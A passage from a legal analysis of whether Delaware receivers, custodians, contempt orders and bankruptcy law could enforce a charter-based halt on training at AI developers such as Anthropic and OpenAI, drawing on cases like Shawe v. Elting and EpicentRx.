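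The second column of the table depends on customers staying with a model that is not improving. Revenue would have to reach about $132 billion a year, roughly double the current rate, to cover costs from late 2027. The company's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but it was releasing new models during that time. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If revenue halved after the first year, the cash would run out around August 2029.

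A halt on training and research would also leave most of the computers idle. Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion, or about 27%, of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. (Kahn describes another $9.7 billion as computing for research, but that figure probably includes researchers' pay, since the two figures together exceed the total for all compute.) Anthropic could try to resell the idle capacity if its contracts allowed it. This would bring in a lot of money, but the most likely buyers are other AI developers, who would use the chips to train their own models.

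### When a creditor could prove insolvency

A creditor would struggle to meet the cash-flow test until the company had nearly run out of money. The court in *Geneius* looked for evidence of current or imminent insolvency, and a company with $115 billion in the bank can pay next month's bills.

The question of irretrievable insolvency could arise much earlier. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next several years, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner, it can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Normally a promise to buy computing next year is not a debt today, because the company will get the computing in return. Under an open-ended halt on all computing, a creditor could argue that Anthropic will get nothing it can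 use, so the minimum payments are liabilities. They total $276 billion, more than Anthropic's cash.

Anthropic would reply that its models and other intellectual property are worth far more than the gap. Before the shares began trading, Tully reported an expected stock market value of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. But a full freeze would destroy much of that value for Anthropic, because it could not run the models. The weights would still be valuable to a buyer that could run them. A judge would have to decide whether to value the weights at what they are worth to the frozen company or at what a rival would pay, and that choice could determine whether the company is insolvent.

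The other half of the test is whether the business has a reasonable prospect of continuing. As with a claim that the company has abandoned its business, a stated condition for restarting would help the company, while an order with no end date would help the creditor.

Anthropic might also argue that it is excused from paying its suppliers because the court order makes performance impossible. A supplier would probably defeat that argument by replying that the order enforces a promise Anthropic chose to put in its own charter, and that the order prevents Anthropic from using computers but doesn't prevent it from paying for them.

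### What the creditors would want

A receiver for an insolvent developer must first consider how to pay its creditors. Section 294 requires the receiver to file an inventory of everything the company owns, with the nature and probable value of each asset. The inventory would have to include a value for the model weights, which would probably be the most valuable asset after any remaining cash.

The most obvious way for a receiver to raise money is to sell the corporation's assets, but a charter promise to stop training does not automatically bind the buyer. The court could refuse to approve a sale unless the buyer accepted the same restrictions, but that buyer would pay less, and the creditors would object.

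Anthropic's biggest creditors might also be the keenest bidders in a sale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply its computing, own shares in it and, as Forlini points out, compete with it. If Anthropic stopped paying them, each could have a claim for many billions of dollars and a strong commercial interest in acquiring Claude. A safety-minded stockholder could object to a sale, but would be paid last.

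Creditors who preferred to keep the company operating would push the receiver to resume work. Under a full freeze, they would first want to resume inference, since it produces revenue. They might then want to resume training too, to keep customers from leaving. The judge could forbid this, because section 291 lets the court set the receiver's powers. But doing so would impose losses on suppliers and employees to enforce a promise they never made, under a section meant partly to protect them.

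Delay would strengthen these arguments, because chips and models lose value as better ones come out. Under section 297, if liens on property that is losing value are in dispute, the court can order the receiver to sell the property free of those liens and hold the proceeds until the dispute is resolved. A lender with a disputed lien on a developer's chips could ask for such a sale. If the developer stopped paying rent on leased chips, the leasing company would take them back and look for a new customer, quite possibly another AI developer.

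Some creditors can collect without waiting for the receiver. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in old interest-free loans, and Zinner explains that when they mature, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. If a halt covered only training, Amazon could therefore withhold revenue that was supposed to keep the company running.

Section 300 gives employees, but not senior officers, a claim on the company's assets for up to two months' wages, ahead of its other debts. A receiver who needed engineers to keep a freeze in place would have to find money to pay them beyond that amount, and other creditors would question the spending.

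The receivership could also end while the halt is still needed. If the company finds new money and is no longer insolvent, section 301 lets the court stop a liquidation and order the receiver to return the remaining property. The same executives would then control the computers again, even if no model had passed its test.

Delaware law allows a company to include a clause in its charter, under section 102(b)(2), that commits future creditors and stockholders to a procedure for reaching a compromise over its debts. Section 302 lets the Court of Chancery enforce the compromise, pause lawsuits against the company in the meantime and appoint a temporary receiver. In principle, creditors could accept lower payments for as long as a halt lasted. They would presumably want something in return, and any of them could try to move the matter into federal court.

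### Bankruptcy

A company as large as Anthropic would probably end up in federal bankruptcy court. It can file for bankruptcy itself, and a small group of unpaid creditors can usually force it into bankruptcy. Federal courts have generally refused to let a state receivership order prevent a filing, but they have disagreed about whether the board or the receiver can file for the company.

A bankruptcy filing immediately triggers the automatic stay under section 362 of the federal Bankruptcy Code. The stay stops most lawsuits against the company and most attempts to take or control its property. It would stop a stockholder's lawsuit to enforce a pause, and it would stop Amazon's deductions unless the bankruptcy judge allowed them.

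The stay would also apply to the receiver. Section 543 of the Bankruptcy Code normally requires him to hand over the company's property once he learns of the bankruptcy, and to do nothing with it except preserve it. The bankruptcy judge can leave him in charge if that would be better for the creditors and, if the company is solvent, the stockholders. The section does not mention public safety.

A company in chapter 11 bankruptcy tries to reorganise its debts and stay in business. Its existing managers normally run it, though a judge can replace them with a trustee for fraud, gross mismanagement or similar reasons. Executives who had lost control of the computers to a Delaware receiver might therefore regain it by filing for bankruptcy.

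A company need not be insolvent to file for bankruptcy, but it has to file in good faith. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ordered the dismissal of LTL Management's bankruptcy case. LTL was a subsidiary that Johnson & Johnson had created to deal with lawsuits over its talcum powder, and the court found that it was not in financial distress. Anthropic would face the same objection in the first year of a halt. By the second year of a full freeze, it would have a much better claim to be in distress. It could also file in California, where a different appeals court sets the precedents.

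Bankruptcy could even remove the promise to stop training. Under section 303 of the Delaware Code, a bankrupt Delaware corporation can change its charter or replace its directors without a vote of the directors or stockholders if the bankruptcy court directs it to. A charter change made this way could remove a pause clause protected by a supermajority requirement. At Anthropic, it could also remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect most of the board.

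The outlook may be better if a halt covers only training. A company that used bankruptcy to drop the computing contracts it no longer needed could be quite profitable for a while by selling access to its existing models. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject contracts that neither side has finished performing. The supplier then has a claim for damages, which usually ranks with the company's other unsecured debts and may be paid only in part. If Anthropic kept only the roughly 27% of its committed capacity that inference seems to need, it would pay about $19 billion for compute in the first year, and on the earlier assumptions its revenue would exceed its costs by more than $30 billion.

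The rejected suppliers would have a large say in whether that happened, because creditors vote on a reorganisation plan. They would probably accept the halt only if the income from an ageing model exceeded what they could get from selling the weights or restarting training, which seems unlikely while rivals were releasing new models.

### The police power exception

Section 362(b)(4) makes an exception to the automatic stay for a "governmental unit" that is enforcing its police and regulatory power, meaning its authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. The government can continue such a case and enforce a judgment it has won, as long as the judgment is not for money. A regulator with an order against a training run could therefore keep enforcing it after the developer filed for bankruptcy.

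A stockholder cannot use this exception, however dangerous the model is, because he is not a governmental unit. A lawsuit to enforce a charter promise is private even if he brings it for the public's benefit.

A state attorney general is in a better position. If OpenAI went bankrupt and California's Attorney General tried to enforce the safety terms of the 2025 memorandum, the company would say that he was enforcing a contract, like any other party to one. He would probably have the better argument, because courts usually ask whether the government is trying to protect the public or its own financial interests, and California would not make money from an order to stop training. It is less certain that the exception would let him keep a state receiver in control of the company's property than that it would let him enforce an order not to train.

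Whether a court order survives bankruptcy can depend on what it requires, as the US Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Ohio v. Kovacs* shows. Ohio had won an order requiring William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site. When he failed to do so, a state court appointed a receiver, who took possession of the site. Kovacs then filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court decided that by this point Ohio wanted only money from him for the cleanup, and that his bankruptcy could wipe out that debt. It did not extend that ruling to an order against further pollution, and it added that anyone in possession of the site had to obey Ohio's environmental laws. An order not to train is more like an order not to pollute than a bill for a cleanup, so it has a better chance of surviving bankruptcy than a system of fines would.

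A halt required by statute would be stronger still. Federal law requires whoever manages a bankrupt company's property to follow the valid laws of the state where the property is. If a state banned training above a certain scale, the ban would apply to the company's managers in bankruptcy, to a trustee, and to anyone who bought the weights and trained them further in that state. A promise in the company's charter is not such a law. A stockholder relying on one could ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay so his lawsuit could proceed, or to appoint a trustee, but the judge would also be hearing from suppliers owed billions of dollars.

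## Receivers for solvent companies that disobey a court order

Section 322 is much better suited than sections 226 and 291 to a developer that trains in breach of a halt, because it makes disobeying a court order a ground for appointing a receiver. The main problem is that Delaware judges treat a receiver as a last resort, so a developer could finish training the forbidden model before a judge was ready to appoint one.

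### What the applicant has to prove

Under Section 322 of the Delaware Code's *Service of process on corporations*, if a corporation fails to obey "any order or decree of any court of this State" within the time that court set, the Court of Chancery has sufficient ground to appoint a receiver.

So a court must already have ordered the developer to stop, and the developer must have disobeyed. Breaking a promise in the charter is not enough. The order doesn't have to be a final judgment, because the words "any order" seem to cover a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before the lawsuit ends.

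Disobedience is easier to prove than insolvency, which requires clear and convincing evidence. In a contempt case, *Global Capital Partners, LLC v. Green Sapphire Holdings Inc*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) asked only whether the company had more likely than not violated an order that it knew about and was bound by. The violation has to be meaningful rather than technical, and the judge considers any good-faith efforts to comply. A developer that exceeded a training limit by 1% would call the breach technical, and one that split a large run into several smaller ones would say it had been trying to comply. Both arguments are weaker if the order defines the forbidden work precisely.

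A federal court in Wilmington is not a court "of this State", so the section's wording does not cover its orders, just as it does not cover a California court's. If Congress restricted large training runs, the government would probably enforce the law in federal court, and a federal judge who wanted a receiver would have to rely on the federal courts' own powers. The holder of a California judgment could sue on it in Delaware, but would then have to wait for the developer to disobey the Delaware order too before the section applied.

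If a developer moved its legal home to Texas before the judge ruled, the receiver could reach only its Delaware assets, though those might still be valuable. Section 169 of the DGCL treats shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, so the receiver could probably take control of the developer's shares in its Delaware subsidiaries.

### What the receiver can do

Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) explains in *Gandhi-Kapoor v. Hone Capital LLC* that the court can give a section 322 receiver the same powers as a receiver for an insolvent company. He adds that the court can appoint a receiver to enforce its own orders even without section 322, because it inherited the general powers of England's High Court of Chancery. The companies in that case, an LLC and a limited partnership, objected that the earlier cases were about corporations, but Laster called this "a meaningless distinction".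 His view would help an applicant against OpenAI, which has at least one LLC in its group.

The Delaware constitution also bars the legislature from reducing these inherited powers, except where another adequate remedy exists. If the legislature repealed section 322 to stop companies from leaving the state, the Court of Chancery might still appoint a receiver for a developer that disobeyed it.

A judge can grant much narrower powers. Silicon Valley Innovation Company, an LLC with one employee, failed to comply fully with three orders to produce its records. In *Jagodzinski v. Silicon Valley Innovation Company, LLC*, Vice Chancellor Parsons (2012) appointed a receiver but let him do little more than find the records and hand them over. Parsons refused to let the receiver run the business, because that went beyond the contempt. By the same reasoning, a receiver at a developer that disobeyed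 an order to stop training could stop the training but could not change prices or sell the company.

That would be enough power for a halt, but the judge would find it harder to decide how long the receiver should stay. The receiver in *Jagodzinski* was to leave once he had produced the records, but an order not to train has no such end point.

Broad powers do not guarantee results either. *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks, Inc.* (Vice Chancellor Laster, 2018) describes a section 322 receiver who spent five years trying to make a company comply. ZST was a Delaware holding company whose business in China supplied equipment to cable operators. It ignored a judgment requiring it to show its records to Peter Deutsch, one of its largest outside investors. In March 2013, Laster appointed a receiver with full control over ZST's property worldwide and ordered its directors, officers and employees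 to cooperate.

ZST controlled its Chinese business through a chain of three companies, the first two in the British Virgin Islands and the third in Hong Kong. The receiver used the shares at each level to replace the directors of the company below. ZST's chairman, Bo Zhong, challenged him in the British Virgin Islands and lost in July 2013, four months after the receiver's appointment.

The receiver never got control of the Chinese business. Its managers would not let a potential buyer into the building, and Zhong transferred about $3 million of property to a company that his son controlled. The receiver's fees and expenses had reached about $2 million by October 2013. In 2018 the receiver asked for warrants to arrest Zhong and his son. Laster gave them another 60 days, partly because the earlier orders had given them general duties rather than specific acts to complete by set dates.

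The executives of an American AI developer live within easy reach of American courts, so a judge could pressure them much sooner. But a receiver would still have to work down from the parent company to whichever subsidiary holds the cloud contracts, and would need help from the people with the passwords.

The developer might also file for bankruptcy to escape the receiver. In *Global Capital*, Laster cites federal decisions under which the automatic stay does not block a contempt finding needed to uphold the dignity of a court's order. A Delaware judge might therefore be able to continue the contempt case even if the receiver had to hand over the company's property.

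### How EpicentRx avoided a receiver

In *Stephen Davis v. EpicentRx, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) did not appoint a receiver for a company that had disobeyed the court for more than a year. Davis, the former corporate secretary of the biotechnology company EpicentRx, became a defendant in a California lawsuit in April 2022. The company was supposed to advance his legal fees, which means paying them during the case, but it refused. He sued in Delaware and won in September 2024. That December the court issued an order setting out how he should submit his bills and how the company should pay them.

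EpicentRx still did not pay, and its excuses included wildfires in California and a dispute over insurance. In September 2025 a magistrate of the Court of Chancery held the company in contempt and fined it $5,000. A second contempt order in October added more than $45,000 in backdated fines, plus $2,500 a day from then on. Davis asked for a receiver in December and again in January.

On 12 February 2026, the day before the scheduled hearing, EpicentRx wired him nearly $270,000. The payment covered his undisputed fees in the California case up to mid-December, with interest, but not the accumulated daily fines of about $425,000, the original $5,000, or what he had spent on the contempt motions.

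The magistrate appointed a receiver anyway on 2 March, finding that repeated contempt rulings and rising fines had not brought full compliance (Rutz, 2026, *Chancery Orders Receiver As EpicentRx Fails To Pay $425K*). The receiver's only task was to get Davis the rest of his money, but the order gave the receiver full control over the company's property.

Will cancelled the appointment on 28 April. She agreed that EpicentRx had disobeyed the court and that section 322 therefore allowed a receiver. But a judge who enforces an order must use "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed", and must try milder measures before putting a receiver in charge of a solvent company. The contempt orders were meant to get Davis's legal fees paid, and EpicentRx had now paid them. It still owed only the penalties and the cost of the contempt motions. Using a receiver to collect those would punish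 the company rather than make it comply, and would disrupt its business too much.

Will called the company's conduct inexcusable but held that egregious delay does not justify a receiver "once the primary harm has been cured". She gave the two sides 30 days to settle what was left.

### How soon a judge might appoint one

Hone Capital, a venture capital firm, and the fund it managed had also failed to advance legal fees. They owed about $946,000 to Hone's former chief financial officer, Purvi Gandhi-Kapoor. Laster held them in contempt and imposed a fine of $1,000 a day, starting a week later, but refused to appoint a receiver at that point. Gandhi-Kapoor had told him that the companies were considering an asset sale that would leave them insolvent. He said a receiver could be warranted if they kept ignoring the order and she provided more detailed evidence.

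Other companies got a receiver sooner than EpicentRx did.

| Company | What the court had ordered | Time from the order to the decision on a receiver | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZST | Show records to a stockholder | Under 4 months | Appointed at the first finding of contempt |
| Silicon Valley Innovation Company | Produce records | 6 months | Appointed with narrow powers, after three orders |
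| Hone Capital and its fund | Advance legal fees | 3½ months | Refused for the time being |
| EpicentRx | Advance legal fees | 15 months | Appointed after two rounds of fines, then cancelled 8 weeks later |

ZST had ignored the court completely, and Parsons did not trust Silicon Valley Innovation Company's only employee to produce the records. A large AI developer, by contrast, would send good lawyers to court and promise to comply, which would make a milder measure look adequate.

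The court sometimes appoints a receiver without trying a fine first. In August 2025, ch-aviation reported that a magistrate had imposed both a receiver and a conditional fine of $500 a day on 777 Partners, a Miami investment firm. The firm owed its former finance chief nearly $600,000 in legal expenses, but had paid other law firms $6.1 million over 14 months. The receiver's only job was to get him paid, and the initial term was 59 days. The firm pleaded financial hardship, and the magistrate replied that hardship is not the same as impossibility. A developer that complained about the cost of a halt could expect a similar reply.

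However, 777 Partners is a poor example of a healthy company, since it was in chapter 11 bankruptcy by August 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *777 Partners Gets New DIP Offer After Contentious Hearing*).

An applicant could also argue that no realistic fine would stop a large developer. According to Laster, a daily fine has to exceed what the company gains by disobeying. He estimated Hone's gain by applying the average return on venture capital, 25.4% a year, to the unpaid $946,000. This gave about $659 a day, which he rounded up to $1,000.

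By a similar estimate, Anthropic would pay about $141 million a day for machines it could not use if a halt on training and research idled the roughly 73% of its compute that does not serve customers. This estimate is based on the $70.7 billion due in the first year. An effective fine would probably have to be at least $141 million a day, but the highest daily fine among the earlier cases Laster lists is $30,000.

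A judge would be reluctant to fine a company $141 million a day, because the cost would fall on its stockholders, including the one who asked for the halt. The court faced a smaller version of this problem in 2013, when the company Fuqi had not held an annual meeting as ordered. Fox Rothschild's *Receiver Appointed for Limited Basis* explains that the court refused to impose a significant fine because it would only hurt the stockholders, and instead appointed a receiver with limited tasks. A receiver who stops only the forbidden jobs at an AI developer might also do less damage than a fine large enough to make the company obey, and an applicant could present the receiver as the milder measure.

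### Solvent companies that have not broken an order

The Court of Chancery can use its general equitable power to deal with fraud, gross mismanagement and similar emergencies even if a company has not disobeyed an order, but judges use it over a solvent company only when nothing milder would prevent the loss. Both Laster and Will quote a 1942 federal decision that calls a receiver for a solvent company a "heroic" remedy.

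This route would appeal to someone who wants a halt because it is faster. A stockholder could apply for a receiver during the first forbidden run, without first winning an order and waiting for the developer to break it. The case for a receiver would be fairly strong if executives had falsified a safety test or hidden a training run from the board, because a judge could not rely on what they said afterward.

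If there were no deception, the stockholder would have to argue that directors who knowingly break the company's charter are grossly mismanaging it. The directors would point to rising revenue and argue that the judge could order them to stop, which is a milder remedy than a receiver. At a first hearing, the second argument would nearly always succeed. The stockholder would get an injunction, and would need section 322 if the company disobeyed it.

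### A developer that finishes the model and then stops

Suppose the Court of Chancery forbids a developer from training models above a certain scale, and the developer continues a run that exceeds the limit. The run finishes before the contempt hearing, where the company tells the judge that it has stopped and will not start another.

The judge could still hold the company in contempt. In 1973 dockworkers in Wilmington stopped work despite an injunction, once for only about an hour. In an opinion by Justice Duffy, *City of Wilmington v. General Teamsters Local Union 326* (1974), the Delaware Supreme Court decided that their union could be in civil contempt even though its officers were not, and left the remedy to the trial judge. Commercial Division Blog's *Court Grants Civil Contempt for Failure to Cooperate with Court-Appointed Receiver* (2024) describes a New York case in which the court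 found a defendant in contempt even though it had complied with parts of an order after a receiver asked for the finding. But *EpicentRx* shows that a company can be in contempt without the court appointing a receiver.

The developer would rely heavily on that case. It would argue that the order forbade training and the training has stopped, so a receiver would have nothing to enforce and could only be a punishment. The facts of *EpicentRx* help the developer more than they first seem to, because Will treated the late payment as a cure even though the delay had put Davis at risk of irreparable harm for more than a year. In *Gandhi-Kapoor*, Laster reasoned that a delay in paying legal fees can do such harm, because someone who cannot afford a proper defence may lose the case, and interest on the late payment will not make up for that.

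The applicant would reply that the harm Davis risked had not happened. He was still incurring bills in his California case in December 2025, and could continue to defend himself once he had the money. A finished model, by contrast, is what the order was supposed to prevent. The company can run it, copy it and use it to build the next one even after training stops.

The applicant has the better argument about the harm, but that alone does not justify a receiver. A receiver whose only task is to stop a training run is useless once the run is over. A receiver who controlled the finished weights could still help, but the order determines whether that control is allowed. If the order forbids only training, the developer can keep the model without disobeying. If it also forbids keeping or using a model trained in breach, the developer disobeys every day that it holds the weights, and a receiver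 could secure or delete them. Halt orders should therefore include this second prohibition.

If the original order lacked it, the judge might add it later. Delaware judges have tried to take away what someone gained by disobeying. Potter Anderson's *TR Investors, LLC v. Genger, C.A. No. 3994-VCS (December 9, 2009)* describes a founder who deleted documents from his company's computers in breach of an order. The court designed its sanctions so that he would not benefit from the missing evidence. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Orders Extraordinary Remedy* (2022) describes a 2022 case in which the court reversed a transaction by taking shares from a party in contempt and giving them to its opponent.

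Ordering a developer to delete a model worth billions of dollars would be a much bigger step. A judge might prefer to have the weights locked away until the model passed its safety test. Under the least-power rule, the developer would probably get a chance to lock them away itself before a receiver did.

The fact that nobody can undo a finished run helps the applicant most while the run is still going. The least-power rule requires an adequate measure, and a fine is inadequate if it cannot stop the run before it finishes, so the applicant could ask for a receiver at the first breach. Laster's reasoning about legal fees would help, because he treated a risk that grows each day as a present danger. The developer would quote Will's statement that a court must exhaust lesser measures first, and would offer to stop that afternoon, which most judges would probably accept once.

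The developer could abuse that patience by pausing the run before each hearing and restarting it afterwards from the last saved copy, losing very little progress. If judges looked only at whether the developer was complying on the day of the hearing, they would never appoint a receiver.

Parsons cites a better precedent for this situation, *Carlson v. Hallinan* (2006), in which the court approved a receiver because the people in charge had repeatedly breached their duties and would have kept doing so without one. A developer that restarted training after assuring a judge it had stopped would fit that description. A Delaware judge probably wouldn't put a receiver in charge of a large, solvent developer any earlier than that, and by then the forbidden model might already be finished.

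## Whether an officer told to continue the business may stop part of it

A custodian's default instructions seem to rule out a halt. Section 226(b) gives him all the powers of a receiver for an insolvent company, but his authority is "to continue the business of the corporation" and not to liquidate it, "except when the Court shall otherwise order". No known Delaware decision settles whether he may suspend a company's main activity while keeping the company alive.

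A stockholder who wanted a custodian to stop training could make four claims:

1. The Court of Chancery decides what powers a custodian has and how long he serves.
2. A custodian can stop one activity and still be continuing the business.
3. A court that may order the sale or liquidation of a company may also order something less drastic.
4. If the charter requires a pause, the business he has to continue is one that pauses.

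The stockholder may not need all of them. If a company that has stopped training is still continuing its business, the custodian is acting within his default instructions and doesn't need the exception. He needs it if the halt goes so far that nobody could call the result a continuing business.

### The court sets the powers

In *Giuricich*, Chief Justice Herrmann read section 226(b) as the upper limit on a custodian's powers, within which the Court of Chancery chooses which powers to grant and for how long. The custodian he ordered for Emtrol could decide any question on which the directors were not unanimous. The custodian's decision bound the company's officers and counted as the company's act. A custodian with that power at an AI developer could stop a training run, and the executives would have to obey.

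The objection comes from the same opinion, in which Herrmann wanted the custodian's powers "sharply limited" and the court's involvement in the business kept to a minimum. He also thought the legislature had deliberately narrowed the job in 1967, when it replaced the old deadlock receiver with a custodian. Later judges have been cautious too. Samaha's law review note *Shawe v. Elting* (2018) describes *Miller v. Miller*, in which two brothers owned a pair of youth camps. The judge gave the custodian a two-year term and let him break deadlocks, but not sell or divide the land.

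This objection affects how willing a judge would be to grant the power, not whether the power exists. An order would arguably intrude less than Emtrol's custodian did if it stopped training runs above a stated size and left hiring, prices and customers to the executives.

The length of a halt is a bigger difficulty. The trial judge in the TransPerfect case rejected the idea of a custodian who would break ties between the two founders, because the founders were young and might need one for decades. The judge did not want "essentially perpetual oversight" of a company's internal affairs. A halt with no end date is open to the same objection, so an applicant would do better to ask for a fixed term that the judge can renew.

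### Stopping one activity while continuing the business

Companies often close factories and drop products without going out of business. A custodian who had to keep every activity going could not manage the company. An AI developer that stopped training but kept selling access to its existing models would still be running a large business.

But training the next model is a major part of a developer's business, and *Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017) gives the developer a good argument against stopping it. TransPerfect was profitable, but its founders could not agree on acquisitions, which had generally accounted for 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue. The Delaware Supreme Court counted this inability to grow as part of the irreparable injury to the business. A developer that could not train would argue that it was suffering the same injury, and that the custodian, whose job is to end such injuries,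 was causing it.

That argument is persuasive against a halt of several years. It is much weaker against a pause of a few months to repeat a safety test, because such a pause is more like closing a factory for repairs. Even a brief freeze on all computing, including inference, would be very hard to describe as continuing the business, so an applicant who wanted one would have to rely on the exception.

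### Whether the power to sell includes the power to suspend

The main dispute about the exception arose because the Court of Chancery ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a solvent company, over the objection of Philip Shawe, one of its two founders. In *Shawe v. Elting*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order four to one, with Justice Seitz writing for the majority and Justice Valihura dissenting.

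Section 226(b) makes three exceptions to the custodian's default duty to continue the business: when the court orders otherwise, when the company has abandoned its business, and when the charter of certain closely held companies gives a stockholder the right to dissolve them. Valihura reasoned that the last two both involve ending a business, so the first should be limited to orders of the same kind, such as liquidation or dissolution. The sale of a thriving company does not end its business. She also rejected the argument that a court that can liquidate a company must also be able to sell it, because in her view a sale is a different remedy, not a milder version of liquidation.

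Seitz replied that the exceptions are separate because the legislature joined them with the words "and except". On his reading, the custodian continues the business unless the court orders otherwise, and the court can order a sale. He also thought the distinction between a sale and a liquidation made no practical difference at TransPerfect. The parent was a holding company, so liquidating its assets would have meant selling the operating business anyway.

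Much of Valihura's dissent would not count against a halt. Her main concern was that stock is personal property. Where Delaware's corporate statute allows someone to take it from an unwilling owner, as in a merger, it does so expressly, and section 226 has no such express language. A halt takes nobody's shares, and because it discontinues part of the business, it is closer to her examples than the sale was. But a liquidation normally ends with the owners collecting whatever is left, while a halt leaves them holding shares in a company that is paying for idle chips, and some might prefer a sale.

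Seitz's wording also only partly helps an applicant. In one passage he says the exception modifies the phrase about liquidation. On that reading, the court can order a custodian to liquidate, but a custodian who is not liquidating must still continue the business. In other passages he treats the exception as applying to the whole duty, which would allow a suspension. He had no reason to choose between the two readings, because nobody had asked for a suspension.

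*Forum Mobile* also counts against the argument that the power to do something drastic includes the power to do something milder. The Court of Chancery could have had the defunct shell company liquidated, but Vice Chancellor Laster decided that it could not have the company revived, which most people would consider milder. An applicant would answer that Laster was applying the special exception for abandoned businesses. In a footnote, he contrasts such companies with active ones, where a custodian may continue the business "or take such other action as the court determines". Those words would easily cover a halt, but they are a passing remark in a case about a company with no business.

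### How much the majority's reading is worth

Shawe's lawyers had not made the statutory argument in the Court of Chancery. Under its rules, the Supreme Court normally considers only questions fairly presented to the trial judge, so the majority held that Shawe had waived the argument. It then explained at length, mainly in response to the dissent, why the argument would have failed anyway.

Valihura thought the argument was part of Shawe's general objection to a sale, and so properly before the court. She called the majority's answer "pure dicta", meaning remarks that are unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later judges. A lawyer relying on the majority would instead call its answer a second reason for the decision.

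A trial judge would be unlikely to ignore what four Supreme Court justices wrote about the statute. Laster adopted their reading in *Forum Mobile*, although his result did not depend on what a custodian may do at a deadlocked company. Samaha agrees with the dissent and thinks the court should have tried other remedies first. The Supreme Court could abandon that reading fairly easily, since it would only have to reject its answer to a question it had said was waived.

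So the Court of Chancery probably has the power to order a custodian to suspend training, but an applicant should expect an appeal. The applicant would also have to explain why a milder remedy would not be enough. Even the majority thought the court should always consider less drastic alternatives before it lets a custodian sell a solvent company, and a judge would probably apply the same caution to a long halt. An order telling the directors to stop training is an obvious alternative.

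### A charter that requires a pause

A pause clause in the charter would considerably strengthen a custodian's case for stopping part of the business. A custodian exercises the company's powers, and the company has no right to break its own charter. If the charter forbids training above a stated scale until a model passes a test, a custodian who stops such training is running the business on the terms its stockholders accepted.

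Seitz offers some indirect support by pointing out that the corporate statute forms part of every Delaware company's charter, so people who buy stock accept the court's power to deal with deadlocks. By the same reasoning, buyers of stock in a company with a pause clause accept the pause. This also partly answers Valihura's concern that owners should have fair notice of what a court might do to them.

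If a majority of the board has voted to continue, there is no deadlock, and the developer would be right to object that a custodian's job is to end one, not to choose policy or enforce the charter. But if the directors are evenly split over whether a model failed its test, the custodian cannot end the deadlock without deciding whether training continues. Herrmann told Emtrol's custodian to resolve such disagreements in whatever way he thought appropriate.

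How much a custodian must decide for himself depends on the wording of the clause. He can follow a rule that bars any training run above a given amount of computation until a named laboratory certifies the previous model. Under a broad purpose such as Anthropic's, he could either train or pause, and the losing side could accuse him of substituting his own policy for the company's.

### Whose interests the officer serves

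A court officer is a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally on behalf of others. At a solvent company, he normally acts for the corporation and its stockholders as a group, including those who opposed his appointment. At an insolvent or defunct company, he must put the creditors first. The people whom a dangerous model might harm are in neither group, so his appointment alone does not give him a duty to them.

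The court can look somewhat beyond the stockholders. Seitz approved of selling TransPerfect as a whole partly because this would protect employees' jobs. But employees are part of the company, unlike the general public, and many at an AI developer would want training to continue.

At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, a custodian who exercised the directors' powers would presumably have to balance the same interests they do. Section 226 doesn't mention this duty, so the judge should include it in the order. Section 365 of the DGCL protects directors' balancing decisions if they are informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve them. With the same protection, a custodian could pause training at great cost to the stockholders, or decide that the benefits of a new model justified the risk.

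OpenAI's arrangements would favour a pause more strongly. Its for-profit directors have committed to disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. If a judge held a custodian to that commitment, the custodian could not cite lost revenue as a reason to keep training. OpenAI might reply that the commitment binds only directors, not a custodian, so the appointing order would need to settle that point too.

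### How far a judge would defer to him

In *B.E. Capital Management Fund LP v. Fund.com Inc*, Laster (2026) explains that the Court of Chancery reviews an officer's decisions under any standard set in the appointing order. If the order sets none, the judge looks afresh at decisions on legal questions and creditors' claims. The judge defers much more to a business decision by a disinterested and independent officer, and in effect requires only that it be rational.

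Fund.com was a defunct company whose receiver was auctioning its claims against a business in liquidation in New Zealand. The receiver let his predecessor, Thomas Braziel, bid, although the court had removed Braziel for disloyalty. Another potential bidder complained that Braziel knew more about the claims than anyone else and would scare off competitors. Laster agreed that this could happen but reasoned that Braziel might also pay the most. He let the decision stand because a sensible receiver could have chosen either option.

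TransPerfect's custodian had similar protection, because the sale order specified a deferential standard. Elizabeth Elting, who co-founded the company with Shawe, raised five objections when the custodian recommended selling it to him. *Court Accepts TransPerfect Sale*, from the trade publication Slator, reports that the judge rejected all five.

A custodian's view that an AI developer's next training run is not worth the risk would probably count as a business decision. Executives who wanted to overturn it would have to show that it was irrational, which is difficult when experts disagree about the danger. A judge might still examine a decision to suspend the main activity of a company worth more than a trillion dollars more closely than the design of a small auction. Whether a model has failed a test in the charter is partly a legal question, and the judge could answer that part without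 deferring to the custodian.

Deference would also protect a custodian who decided to resume training. A stockholder who had sought the custodian's appointment in the hope of a halt could find that decision almost impossible to reverse. Restructuring GlobalView's *B.E. Capital Management Fund LP v. Fund.com Inc*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that creditors can ask for stricter review in the appointing order. Someone seeking a halt could ask for an order that lets the custodian stop training but requires the judge's permission to restart it. The TransPerfect order similarly barred any sale from closing until the court had heard objections and approved it, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2017) explains.

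### What happens if the officer is disloyal

Braziel's time as receiver shows how long a dishonest officer can stay in place. Laster (2024), in *B.E. Capital Management Fund LP v. Fund.com Inc*, gives the history. Braziel ran an investment fund that, by Braziel's account, owned about 20% of Fund.com. His fund applied for a receiver and proposed him. Nobody objected, and the court appointed him in November 2016.

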